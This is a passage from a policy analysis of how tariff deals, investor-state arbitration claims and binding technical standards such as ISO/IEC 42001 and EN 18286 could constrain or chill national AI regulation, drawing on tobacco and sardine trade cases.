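Indonesian critics have made broader predictions. *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (Khalisha, 2026) reports warnings from civil society and industry groups that the agreement could weaken local control over data and favour American technology companies. *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal*, an opinion article in The Jakarta Post (2026), predicts that the technology clauses will last even if the tariff terms weaken. It cites a duty to use only communications suppliers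 that do not compromise security, which covers 5G and 6G networks, satellites and undersea cables. The prediction is plausible for equipment, because a country that has built a network around one supplier cannot cheaply replace it. It is less convincing for AI rules, which a government can rewrite without replacing equipment.

Canada is the clearest evidence that tariff pressure can change digital policy, although it has no Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) with the United States. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later the Canadian government said it would repeal the tax. The timing leaves little doubt that his decision caused the reversal. But a tax on revenue is easier to give up than a safety rule that voters care about, so the case does not show that Canada would abandon AI regulation as quickly.

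In August 2026 the United States sought "digital trade alignment" from Canada. The phrase could cover data flows, taxes, online platforms or AI, and the demand is not evidence that Canada has changed its policy. Canada has no AI statute to amend, so if the demand has an effect, the effect may be that ministers leave a provision out of a future bill. Outsiders would struggle to detect such an omission.

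### Whether such unstable deals can lock anything in

There is a good case that these deals cannot lock in AI governance. Indonesia can leave on 30 days' notice and Bangladesh on 60, while the Paris climate agreement requires a year. None of the three trade agreements has a survival clause. The tariffs behind them depend on one US administration's policy, and the next president may not care whether Indonesia favours a domestic AI company. Politics in partner countries is also unsettled. *Guatemala enfrenta retos para cumplir compromisos del ART con Estados Unidos* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that Guatemalan business leaders fear their government will fail to keep its commitments as an election campaign and a change of government in 2028 approach.

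A country can end its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) at short notice, but the United States could still investigate its AI law under Section 301 and threaten tariffs. The country would regain its legal freedom but remain exposed to the pressure that made it sign. The real cost of leaving is whatever tariff the United States would then impose, which neither side can know when they sign.

The United States still wants these clauses, so this pressure is usually not lock-in. In *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the US Trade Representative's office says it wants the Malaysian deal in force to "lock in benefits for American businesses and workers". It is more accurate to criticize the commitments as premature. Bangladesh's interim government concluded its agreement three days before a parliamentary election, according to Views Bangladesh, leaving an elected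 government to keep or break its promises about digital policy.

The deals could still have lasting effects. Guatemala's reforms would remain law even if its agreement collapsed, and a later congress would have to vote to repeal them. CCIA hopes the agreements will become a template for "evergreen digital trade commitments" in future American negotiations. If that happens, wording that officials wrote quickly to avoid a tariff could reappear in treaties that are much harder to leave.

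A partner can limit the first of these risks by choosing how it complies. Malaysia promised to "repeal or permanently suspend" a directive that requires all internet address lookups to go through local servers. If it suspends the directive and the agreement later ends, a minister could probably restore the old rule without drafting a new one. Governments that have to change their AI rules under threat of tariffs could ask for the same choice between repeal and suspension.

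## Investor claims and the fear of being sued

A government that dislikes another country's AI law may hold back from tariffs for diplomatic reasons. A company that loses money because of the law has fewer such reasons, and an investment treaty may let it seek compensation without its own government's help. It would do so through *investor-state arbitration*, in which a foreign investor sues a government before an international tribunal for breach of a treaty. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026), in *Investor‑state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a study for France's central bank, count more than 2,600 investment agreements in force in 2025 and 1,325 claims between 1987 and 2023. The number of claims is probably too low because no public register exists. Most of these agreements do not mention AI, but their protections are general enough to cover rules on it.

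### How a claim works

Only foreign investors can bring a claim. A domestic company has to use the ordinary courts, even if the same rule harms it just as much. The investor must come from a country that has a treaty with the state it is suing, and must have an investment on that state's territory. A data centre clearly qualifies. Patents, contracts and software usually fit the treaty definitions too, but no published award has settled whether data does (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026, *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*). A company that serves customers over the internet from abroad, with no local office or equipment, may count as a trader rather than an investor, and so have no treaty protection.

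Nearly all investment treaties promise *fair and equitable treatment*, which forbids arbitrary or discriminatory conduct and unfair procedure. Many tribunals also use it to protect an investor's "legitimate expectations". If a ministry promised a company a 20-year licence and cancelled it after two years for no good reason, the company would have a strong claim. Treaties also require compensation for *indirect expropriation*, where the investor still legally owns the property but the state has taken away most of its value or use. A permanent ban that made a data centre worthless might count, but a safety rule that cut its profits by a tenth would not. A third common protection, *national treatment*, forbids treating foreign investors worse than domestic ones in similar circumstances.

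Three arbitrators usually decide the case. The investor chooses one, the state chooses another, and the two sides agree on the third or let an arbitration body appoint one. In *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, Berge and Berger report that cases in their data took 3.8 years on average. They cite an estimate that a government spends almost $5 million defending a case, about five times the cost of an average WTO dispute.

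An investor that wins receives money. Excluding a single $40 billion award against Russia, the average award was $285 million against emerging and developing countries and $113 million against advanced economies, according to Iberrakene and colleagues. Tribunals sometimes base the sum on the profits the investor hoped to make, even if it had not yet made a final decision to invest. Courts in most countries will enforce the award against the state's commercial property.

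An investment treaty obliges a state to compensate investors it has mistreated, but arbitrators do not strike down the state's laws. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, call this a "breach and pay" system. A government that lost a case over an AI rule could pay the award and keep the rule. It may have to pay more than once, however, because earlier awards do not bind later tribunals, so a second investor can sue over the same rule.

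### Regulatory chill

*Regulatory chill* occurs when a government weakens, delays or abandons a rule because it fears a legal claim. It is harmful only if the rule was worth having. Governments sign investment treaties partly to restrain themselves, so a treaty that deters a ministry from seizing a foreign factory is working as intended.

Chill can take several forms. The broadest is general caution, where officials check every draft for anything that might provoke an investor. A government may also give way to a particular threat. In Ghana, for example, mining companies from the United States, Canada and South Africa threatened claims, and the government let a small group of companies mine in protected forests despite a 1996 moratorium. People in the country at the time told researchers that the government feared damage to its reputation more than losing a case. Finally, a claim against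 one state can make other states hesitate to copy its rule.

Researchers struggle to measure regulatory chill because a rule that nobody writes leaves no record. Governments do not like to admit that they gave in, and companies have little reason to publicise their threats. The known examples are probably the most dramatic ones. Evidence against chill is also hard to find, since a government that defied a threat looks the same from outside as one that never considered the threat.

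Interviews with officials have produced conflicting evidence on whether the fear of investor claims deters regulation. Berge and Berger describe two Canadian studies. One, based on interviews with more than 100 officials, found no consistent sign of chill among regulators. Another, based on interviews with more than 50 environment and trade officials in Ontario, found that the province had changed policies because of possible claims. Both findings could be right, because the people who write environmental rules may never see the drafts that trade lawyers stop.

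### The tobacco packaging cases

The best-known evidence comes from tobacco companies' claims. Philip Morris filed a claim against Uruguay on February 19, 2010, according to IISD. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of the packet and limited each brand to a single version, so shops could not sell a "light" variety beside the ordinary one. In 2011 another Philip Morris company sued Australia over plain packaging, which replaces logos and brand colours with a standard design.

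Both states won. In December 2015 the tribunal in the Australian case refused to hear the claim, because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when it could already foresee the dispute. The tribunal therefore never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty. In July 2016 the tribunal in the Uruguayan case did decide the substance and found that neither rule was a breach, although one of the three arbitrators partly dissented. *Investment Treaty Disputes*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, quotes that tribunal as writing that makers of harmful products can have "no expectation that new and more onerous regulations will not be imposed".

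Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) takes these results as evidence against the whole theory. Critics had presented the two claims as perfect examples of chill, yet both laws survived and Uruguay would probably recover its legal costs. This fairly answers anyone who predicted that arbitrators would side with the tobacco industry, and it shows that a small country can keep a rule in force throughout a claim.

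But the theory is about what governments do before they know the result. When New Zealand's government announced plans for plain packaging in 2013, it said that tobacco companies might sue, as they had in Australia, and that it would have to manage the legal risk. Parliament did not pass the law until September 14, 2016, nine months after Australia's win. Ministers rarely name a legal threat so openly, so this is better evidence than most. It is not conclusive, because several countries were also challenging Australia's law at the WTO and British American Tobacco ran a public campaign in New Zealand. *Constraining Government Regulatory Authority*, Crosbie's dissertation comparing the two countries, describes that campaign.

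New Zealand did get the information it was waiting for, so one could defend its delay as a sensible use of option value, but smoking continued to harm people in the meantime. The longer a claim lasts, the longer other governments wait, so a company can gain from a case it expects to lose. Chriki (2020) compares some investor claims to the lawsuits that companies bring to wear down their critics, and argues that the cost of litigation can push a state to settle whatever the merits. Uruguay might have faced that pressure if the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg had not helped to pay for its defence.

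In the dissertation *Information and risk*, Carolina Moehlecke tested whether New Zealand was typical by tracking anti-smoking policies month by month in 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. While the cases were pending, policies that tobacco companies had challenged spread more slowly than comparable unchallenged ones. Interviews suggested that governments with little experience of arbitration had decided to wait. After the rulings, developed countries promptly adopted the disputed policies, but developing countries did not.

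This is the strongest evidence that claims against one state can delay rules in others. The unchallenged policies show roughly how fast the challenged ones might otherwise have spread, and the change after the rulings is hard to explain without the claims. However, companies presumably sue over the rules that threaten them most, and those rules might have spread slowly anyway because the industry also lobbied hardest against them. The data end in 2016, about a year after the Australian ruling and a few months after the Uruguayan one, so the result for developing countries may show a longer delay rather than a permanent one.

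### What happens to regulation in the states that investors sue

Berge and Berger studied whether investor claims chill environmental policy. Their working paper covers 855 claims against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017, 133 of which challenged environmental measures. They counted the environmental laws, regulations and policies each country issued every year, and checked whether the number fell while claims were pending or after the state lost one.

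They found no overall effect in either situation. Pending claims were associated with fewer new rules only in states with very capable bureaucracies. Just seven countries scored that highly on average: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Austria, Germany, the United States and Belgium. In states with weak bureaucracies, more pending claims were associated with more new rules. The published version, *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021), also reports a stronger negative relationship in states with high bureaucratic capacity.

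They had predicted this pattern for capable states. A well-organised government tells the ministries that write rules about a claim, and its lawyers then spend time checking similar drafts. Some of that delay may be good risk management. The increase in weaker states is harder to interpret, because heavy new regulation might be prompting investors to sue, rather than the claims prompting the regulation.

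The study is good evidence against the idea that every claim stops a country from regulating. It is less informative about whether claims weaken individual rules, because it counts a strict ban and a trivial amendment equally. It also measures chill only in the country the investor sued, so it would miss a delay like New Zealand's.

Moehlecke and colleagues studied what happened to regulations that investors challenged. Of 809 claims filed between 1987 and 2017, they could link 371 to a specific regulation. By 2018, the state had abandoned the regulation in 88 of those cases (23.7%) and kept it in 167. The researchers could not establish what had happened in the other 116.

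| Result of the claim | Cases | Rule abandoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 39 | 34.5% |
| Settled | 28 | 10 | 35.7% |
| State won | 98 | 20 | 20.4% |
| Discontinued | 14 | 3 | 21.4% |
| Still pending | 111 | 14 | 12.6% |

Most surprisingly, states abandoned 20 rules after winning their cases, although no tribunal had found anything wrong with those rules. Moehlecke and colleagues suggest that governments give way to companies that matter to their supply chains. In the year after a claim, the sued country's imports of parts and other inputs in the investor's industry fell by about 12%, although its total imports of such inputs did not measurably change. If they are right, a country that relies on a few foreign companies for computing power would find it hard to keep an AI rule that those companies had challenged.

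Nearly a quarter of these rules were abandoned, but not all because of investor claims. "Abandoned" includes rules that expired, the most common reason, and rules that domestic courts overturned. A single Argentine emergency law, which expired in 2018, accounts for 32 of the claims. Without them the rate would be about 17%. More importantly, the study does not show how many similar rules are abandoned when nobody sues. Governments often repeal rules after a new party wins power, for example, so some of the 88 would have been abandoned anyway. On the other hand, the figure leaves out every rule that a government dropped before the investor filed a claim.

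Recent work on climate policy mostly measures how much governments could have to pay investors. Iberrakene and colleagues report an average award of $593 million against emerging and developing countries in fossil fuel cases, again excluding the award against Russia. They cite estimates that phasing out oil and gas could expose states to claims worth between $92 billion and $340 billion by 2050. The upper figure is about three times what rich countries provided or raised in climate finance for developing countries in 2022. Such sums give governments a reason to hesitate, but they are not evidence that any government has done so. For evidence of hesitation, the study relies on the tobacco research, arguing that oil companies, like tobacco companies, are few, rich and threatened by coordinated international policy.

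Individual energy cases come closer to showing an effect. After the Swedish company Vattenfall filed a claim against Germany over a coal-fired power station, Hamburg issued a more favourable permit for the station. El Salvador, by contrast, faced a claim for refusing a gold mining permit, and its president at the time said he would rather pay than grant the permit.

### Claims by technology companies

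Technology companies have rarely brought claims under investment treaties. Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 disputes up to early 2026, none of them about an AI rule. Investors may have filed other claims confidentially or since then, but governments have no publicly known case that shows how arbitrators would treat AI regulation.

Most of the 14 disputes are about contracts, licences or criminal investigations, and few challenge new regulation. These six are the most useful for thinking about AI:

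| Dispute | What the investor objects to | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei v. Sweden (2021) | Exclusion from 5G phone networks on security grounds | Pending; Huawei reportedly wants more than $625 million |
| Wang Jing and others v. Ukraine (2020) | A freeze on their purchase of an aerospace company, on security grounds | Pending; they want $4.5 billion |
| Uber v. Colombia (2019) | An order against its ride-hailing service | A Colombian court revoked the order, and Uber registered no claim |
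| Neustar v. Colombia (2020) | Refusal to renew its contract to run the ".co" internet domain | Colombia won |
| Einarsson v. Canada (2019) | Disclosure of a company's seismic data without payment | Pending |
| Nexo v. Bulgaria (2024) | A criminal investigation of a cryptocurrency lender | Pending; Nexo wants $3 billion |

Huawei's claim against Sweden is the investor claim most like a dispute over AI safety. Sweden's telecoms regulator excluded the company after the United States alleged that the Chinese government would use its equipment for spying. Huawei says Sweden treated it unfairly, discriminated against it and expropriated its investment. Sweden acted to prevent future harm, as a government would if it restricted an AI system before it had hurt anyone. If the tribunal reaches the substance of the case, its award could show how much evidence of future danger arbitrators expect.

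The Canadian case could help settle whether data counts as an investment, which matters to any AI company whose main local asset is training data. Uber's dispute may not be an example of regulatory chill. A court revoked the order within months of the company's threat, and the threat may not have influenced that decision.

Lightfoot and colleagues expect many more such claims as governments regulate technology. Two of the three work for Cooley, a law firm that could gain business from these disputes, which is a reason for some caution about their forecast. All three acknowledge that it might be wrong, because technology companies generally prefer to settle and few want to sue the government of a country where they hope to keep selling.

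### A claim over an AI rule

Suppose a foreign company spends $2 billion on a data centre for training AI models. Two years after it opens, an AI system causes a serious accident, and the government stops all large training runs for a year. The company says the halt cost it $300 million and files a claim.

The company could easily show that it has an investment, since the building and its chips are in the country. Its claim for indirect expropriation would probably fail, because the halt on training is temporary and the company can still use the chips to run existing models or rent them out for other work. A permanent ban on training would give it a better case, especially if the data centre could not be used for anything else.

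The claim for unfair treatment would depend on what the government had told the company. A general policy of welcoming AI investment would give the company little to rely on, but a signed agreement that it could train models of any size for ten years would put the state at much greater legal risk. The company would also struggle to argue that it never expected strict rules. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction. A tribunal might therefore treat their industry as the tribunal in Uruguay's case treated cigarette makers.

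The government could find a discrimination claim the hardest to defend against. As under the US tariff deals, a neutral limit on computing power may affect only foreign companies. The government could answer that the largest training runs are the most dangerous and that it would stop a domestic company too. That answer would be less convincing if the limit were just above the computing power used to train the national champion's latest model.

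Suppose a new law requires a licence from a foreign developer that sells access to its model online and has no data centre in the country. If the developer also has no local office, staff or assets, it may not count as an investor, in which case its claim would fail at the start. A claim would be much easier to bring if the developer had a local subsidiary and long-term contracts with local customers.

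Licence conditions could also matter, because some recent treaties forbid states to make investors hand over technology. Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that requiring a foreign AI company to show regulators its algorithm or model before approval might break such a ban. If so, companies could enforce something like a source code clause themselves. The argument has a weakness, at least under the draft EU-China investment agreement that they quote, which forbids forced transfers "to a natural person or an enterprise". A regulator that inspects a model in confidence is neither of these. Most bilateral investment treaties also contain no ban on forced technology transfer.

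Even a weak claim has an expected cost. If the owner of the data centre had a one-in-five chance of winning its full $300 million claim, the expected award would be $60 million, and defending the case would add about $5 million. A halt that prevented a major accident would easily be worth $65 million. The government might still hesitate, because a finance minister may worry more about losing $300 million than about the expected cost. That cost rises with every new data centre, and would be $650 million for ten centres with ten separate claims.

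A government that delays regulation until it understands AI better gives foreign companies time to build under the existing rules, which makes later regulation more expensive. An investment treaty can therefore help entrench the absence of a rule. The government can reduce the problem by telling investors from the start that it expects to tighten the rules and by refusing to promise them stability. This costs little and doesn't commit the government to anything, although some investors may go elsewhere.

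Stopping a practice that companies have already invested in is also more likely to provoke a claim than requiring approval beforehand. If a licensing law came into force before anyone had built a data centre, a company could hardly argue that the licence requirement had surprised it. This gives governments a reason to pass a basic domestic law early and leave its detailed conditions open.

### How states can defend AI rules

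States win more often than they lose. Iberrakene and colleagues report the following results for finished cases:

| | State won | Investor won | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 53.8% | 30.3% | 15.9% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 40.5% | 34.2% | 25.3% |

Most settlements involve a payment by the state, so poorer countries end up paying in more than half of their cases. But these figures cover every kind of dispute, including outright seizures of property and unpaid bills, so they are a poor guide to how a state would do when defending a safety rule it applied fairly.

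A state can argue that it was using its ordinary power to protect the public. Tribunals generally accept this defence if the government acted in good faith, followed a fair procedure and did not discriminate, and they tend to examine the procedure more closely than the policy itself. Although Lightfoot and colleagues look closely for opportunities for investors, they think claims against restrictions on technologies with untested risks would be unlikely to succeed. A regulator could improve its chances by publishing its reasons, consulting the companies and giving them time to adapt. An emergency halt leaves no time for most of this, so a government that might need one should set out the conditions for it in advance.

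Many treaties also contain an exception for national security. Some let the state decide for itself whether the exception applies, while others leave that decision to the tribunal, and tribunals have usually read exceptions narrowly. As in trade agreements, such an exception would suit rules on AI that could help someone build a weapon, but not rules on unfair hiring software. The separate defence of necessity is even harder to use, because the state must show that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.

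Uruguay had another advantage that a government regulating AI might lack. According to Roosevelt Forward's *What the Close Decision on Philip Morris Tells Us About ISDS* (2016), the arbitrators considered it crucial that the international community had identified the problem and proposed the solution through the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. A country with few scientists of its own could rely on that work. There is much less agreement about which AI systems are dangerous or what to do about them, so a small country that acted first would have to defend its own evidence.

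This is a reason to make some international commitments early. Even a general treaty that recognised the main risks of AI and listed acceptable responses could help its members defend their domestic rules. It would help less with a rule that went well beyond the treaty, and it could hurt if arbitrators treated the listed responses as the most a state could reasonably do. Negotiators could prevent that by stating in the treaty that members may adopt stricter measures.

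Newer investment treaties protect regulators better. Under the agreement between Canada and the EU, a change in the law is not a breach merely because it reduces an investor's expected profits. The CPTPP lets its members block investor claims over tobacco control. Some governments have gone further. Moehlecke and Wellhausen (2022) write that a growing number of states in the Global South are reconsidering or rejecting their investment treaties. Brazil has never accepted investor-state arbitration, yet its foreign investment in 2023 was 3% of national income, about the median for South America. Brazil's large market may explain that, so a smaller country could have more to lose by refusing.

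A state that signs a careful treaty with one country can still face a claim under an older treaty with another, even after leaving the older treaty if it has a survival clause. Companies can often choose which treaty protects them by owning an investment through a subsidiary in another country, provided they do so before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris's claim against Australia failed because the company restructured too late.

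Governments can sometimes fix an old treaty together. In 2001 the United States, Canada and Mexico issued a joint interpretation that narrowed the guarantee of fair and equitable treatment in the North American Free Trade Agreement. They later replaced that agreement with USMCA, which ended American investors' right to bring new claims against Canada after a transition period that expired in 2023. An American AI developer therefore cannot use USMCA to sue Canada over a licensing law, although a Japanese developer might be able to sue under CPTPP.

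India and the EU are still negotiating their investment protection pact, so they can deal with AI before any investor acquires rights under it. They could copy the tobacco exception and exclude claims over AI safety rules. A complete exclusion would also protect a government that used "safety" as a pretext for favouring its own companies, so presumably the EU or India might resist it. They could instead limit the exclusion to rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign companies, but arbitrators would then have to decide whether a rule qualified, and a government could still face years of litigation before finding out.

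## Technical standards that become binding

Uruguay could cite a World Health Organization convention when it defended its tobacco rules. A government that regulates AI has nothing comparable to cite, but committees of engineers and company staff are writing technical standards that may one day serve the same purpose. These standards are voluntary at first, but they can acquire legal force without an AI treaty, because WTO members have already promised to base many of their rules on international standards, and the EU gives a legal advantage to companies that follow European ones.

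### The WTO duty to use international standards

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, covers *technical regulations*, meaning mandatory rules about products or how companies make them. Article 2.4 requires members to base these rules on relevant international standards, including those whose "completion is imminent", unless the standards would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a rule follows an international standard and pursues an aim that the agreement names, such as safety or national security, a WTO panel presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though the complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

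A ministry takes little legal risk by copying a technical standard and somewhat more by writing its own rule, even if that rule is better.

The first dispute in which the WTO's appeal court ruled on the substance of this agreement was about tinned fish, according to teaching notes from the Jean Monnet Program (2006). A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found around Europe. Peru sold a related Pacific species. A 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, let sellers call such fish "X sardines", where X could be a country, a region or the species. Peru requested consultations on March 20, 2001, according to the UN legal database InforMEA, and won the following year.

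The WTO Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that its regulation was exempt because it was older than the agreement. The regulation was still in force, so it had to comply. The judges also rejected the argument that an international standard counts only if it was adopted by consensus. The EU claimed to have based its regulation on the Codex standard, at least for the European fish, but the judges held that a rule cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. The evidence also did not support the EU's claim that European shoppers took "sardines" to mean only the local species. In 2003 the EU changed the regulation so that shops could sell the Peruvian fish as sardines if the label gave the species.

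On this reasoning, a country's AI law can be challenged for differing from an international standard adopted after the law was passed. If an international standard for testing diagnostic software appeared in 2028, another country could ask why a law from 2024 still required a different test. Even if the defending government's experts had voted against the standard, that would not help its case.

The ruling favours regulators on the burden of proof. The lower panel had required the EU to prove that the standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body required Peru to prove that it was effective and appropriate for the EU's aims. Peru managed this easily because the dispute was about a label. A country challenging an AI safety law would find it harder, especially if the law aimed for fewer failures than the standard allowed. The Jean Monnet Program's notes raise the question of whether the case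 made Codex standards binding in practice. That seems too strong, because a government can still depart from a standard if the challenger can't meet this burden. Enforcement has also weakened since the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, because a government that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing.

The agreement covers goods, but much AI reaches its users as a service. A surgical robot is clearly a product, while a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, which would put it under a separate WTO agreement with much weaker rules on standards. Under that agreement, panels take account of international standards when they judge certain national rules, but governments have no general duty to use them. WTO members have never settled how to classify software that customers download. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee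 on technical barriers to trade in 2021, which makes sense for AI inside machines and medical devices but does not determine whether chatbots are goods or services.

Companies sell the most capable AI models mainly by subscription, so these models are the least exposed to Article 2.4. Negotiators could change this without much debate by extending the standards chapter of a new trade agreement to digital services.

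### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and leaves out

The best-known international standard on AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. Staff must assess the risks of their AI systems and the effects on people, choose controls and explain why they left others out. The organisation then audits itself, corrects what it finds and can pay an outside auditor to certify the result.

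The standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate, and it doesn't require any test of an AI model. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. Two companies that sell hiring software could both be certified even if one company's program made twice as many mistakes as the other's.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard. The Act mainly aims to protect the health, safety and rights of people affected by a product. Its quality management rules also include duties towards the authorities, such as reporting serious incidents.

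If Japan complained at the WTO that the EU should have used ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to show that a standard with no performance requirements could achieve the Act's aims, and that a document about running an organisation is relevant to a rule about products. Both would be difficult to show. The sardines ruling therefore does little to lock countries into ISO/IEC 42001. It would bind them more strongly to a standard that specified how to test one kind of product, because such a standard is much closer to the Codex rule on fish.

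### European standards and the AI Act's timetable

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. According to the *Standard Setting* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission says which parts of the law the standard should cover, a European standards body drafts it, and national members comment and vote on it. After the standard is published, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

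That citation gives the standard its legal effect. A company that follows it enjoys a *presumption of conformity*, so the authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law. Other companies may comply in their own way, but they have to show that their products meet the law's requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standard. If it describes adequate human oversight of a medical AI system in two pages, that text will determine much of what the Act requires in practice.

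The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies share a committee on AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the bodies miss that deadline, the Commission sets a new one of August 2025, which they also miss |
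| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | The European Parliament votes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2, 2027 | New start date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

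The emergency measures put a small group of experts in charge of the six most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. The committee would deal with the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published. Critics could fairly object that this means publishing standards before fixing them, though it does at least commit the committee to an early revision.

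By late 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard with legal effect. It gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects this framework to Article 17 of the AI Act. The other harmonised standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists drafts on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity.

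The risk management standard may be the most important of these. DIN, the German standards body, kept its public enquiry open until November 11, 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), so the standard looks unlikely to be published by the end of the year. EN 18286 went from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal in roughly a year. At the same speed, the risk management standard would have legal effect around September 2027, leaving companies about three months to adjust before the first high-risk rules apply.

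The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to delay the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It gives late standards as one reason. The other main reason was that member states had been slow to set up their own authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

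The extra time also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. The same goes for new units of the same model. A company that launches hiring software in autumn 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the rules. Frequent updates will limit the problem, since a company that redesigns its system has to comply.

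By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. This makes it easier for the Commission to change its approach, but leaves companies less certain whether they comply.

People outside the committees have trouble following how the standards are drafted. On November 27, 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In an earlier letter, the Ombudsman had noted the Commission's position that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes, and found this hard to reconcile with recent court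 rulings. The German edition of the draft on risk management cost at least €173.40 to read.

### Whether a poor standard can outlast a better one

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether an early standard can keep out a better one. W. Brian Arthur gave a theory of how it could in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that each new user makes them more valuable to the next. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. Everyone chooses A because it is worth more when they choose. After 50 people have chosen it, A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 with as many users.

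If users have different tastes, chance matters too. If a few early customers happen to prefer A, its lead can attract people who would otherwise have chosen B. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events, including trivial ones.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the famous example of lock-in. Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY keyboard in the nineteenth century, typists learned it, and employers bought the machines that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

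*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found that the Navy had not compared similar groups of typists when it tested Dvorak's keyboard, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in the tests. In a more careful government study from 1956, retraining on Dvorak's keyboard brought no advantage over giving QWERTY typists more practice. So QWERTY's survival doesn't show that an inferior standard won.

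They also objected more generally that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch. If it is worth less, people are right to keep the existing one, however much they regret the original choice. This is a good test for any claim of lock-in, since a rule can be disappointing and still not be worth replacing.

Experience with management standards mostly supports Liebowitz and Margolis. When ISO and the IEC revised their information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, certified companies had three years to move to the new version. A standards committee can move all users at once, which no typewriter maker could do. The European committee also showed that it could refuse the leading international text. In 2024 it declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with the international bodies, according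 to a newsletter from ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation. A smaller market might not have had that choice.

But their argument about switching works less well for audits. A better keyboard benefits both the typist, who types faster, and the employer. A stricter audit of lending software mainly protects loan applicants, who neither buy the software nor sit on the committee. Certified companies, and the consultants who prepare them for certification, have reasons to keep the existing approach and are well represented when it is reviewed. These concentrated interests could keep a weak audit standard in place even if replacing it would benefit society as a whole. This could happen whether or not David's story about keyboards is true.

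The details of AI standards should be fairly easy to change. The choice to audit a company's procedures instead of testing its models may be harder to undo, because universities, auditors and corporate compliance departments will have trained people to do those audits. There is little evidence either way yet. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by the end of 2028.

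### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Regulators often can't measure what they care about, so they write a substitute into the rule. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Training compute is convenient because developers can estimate it before they finish a model, and at the time it was a reasonable guide to what a model could do.

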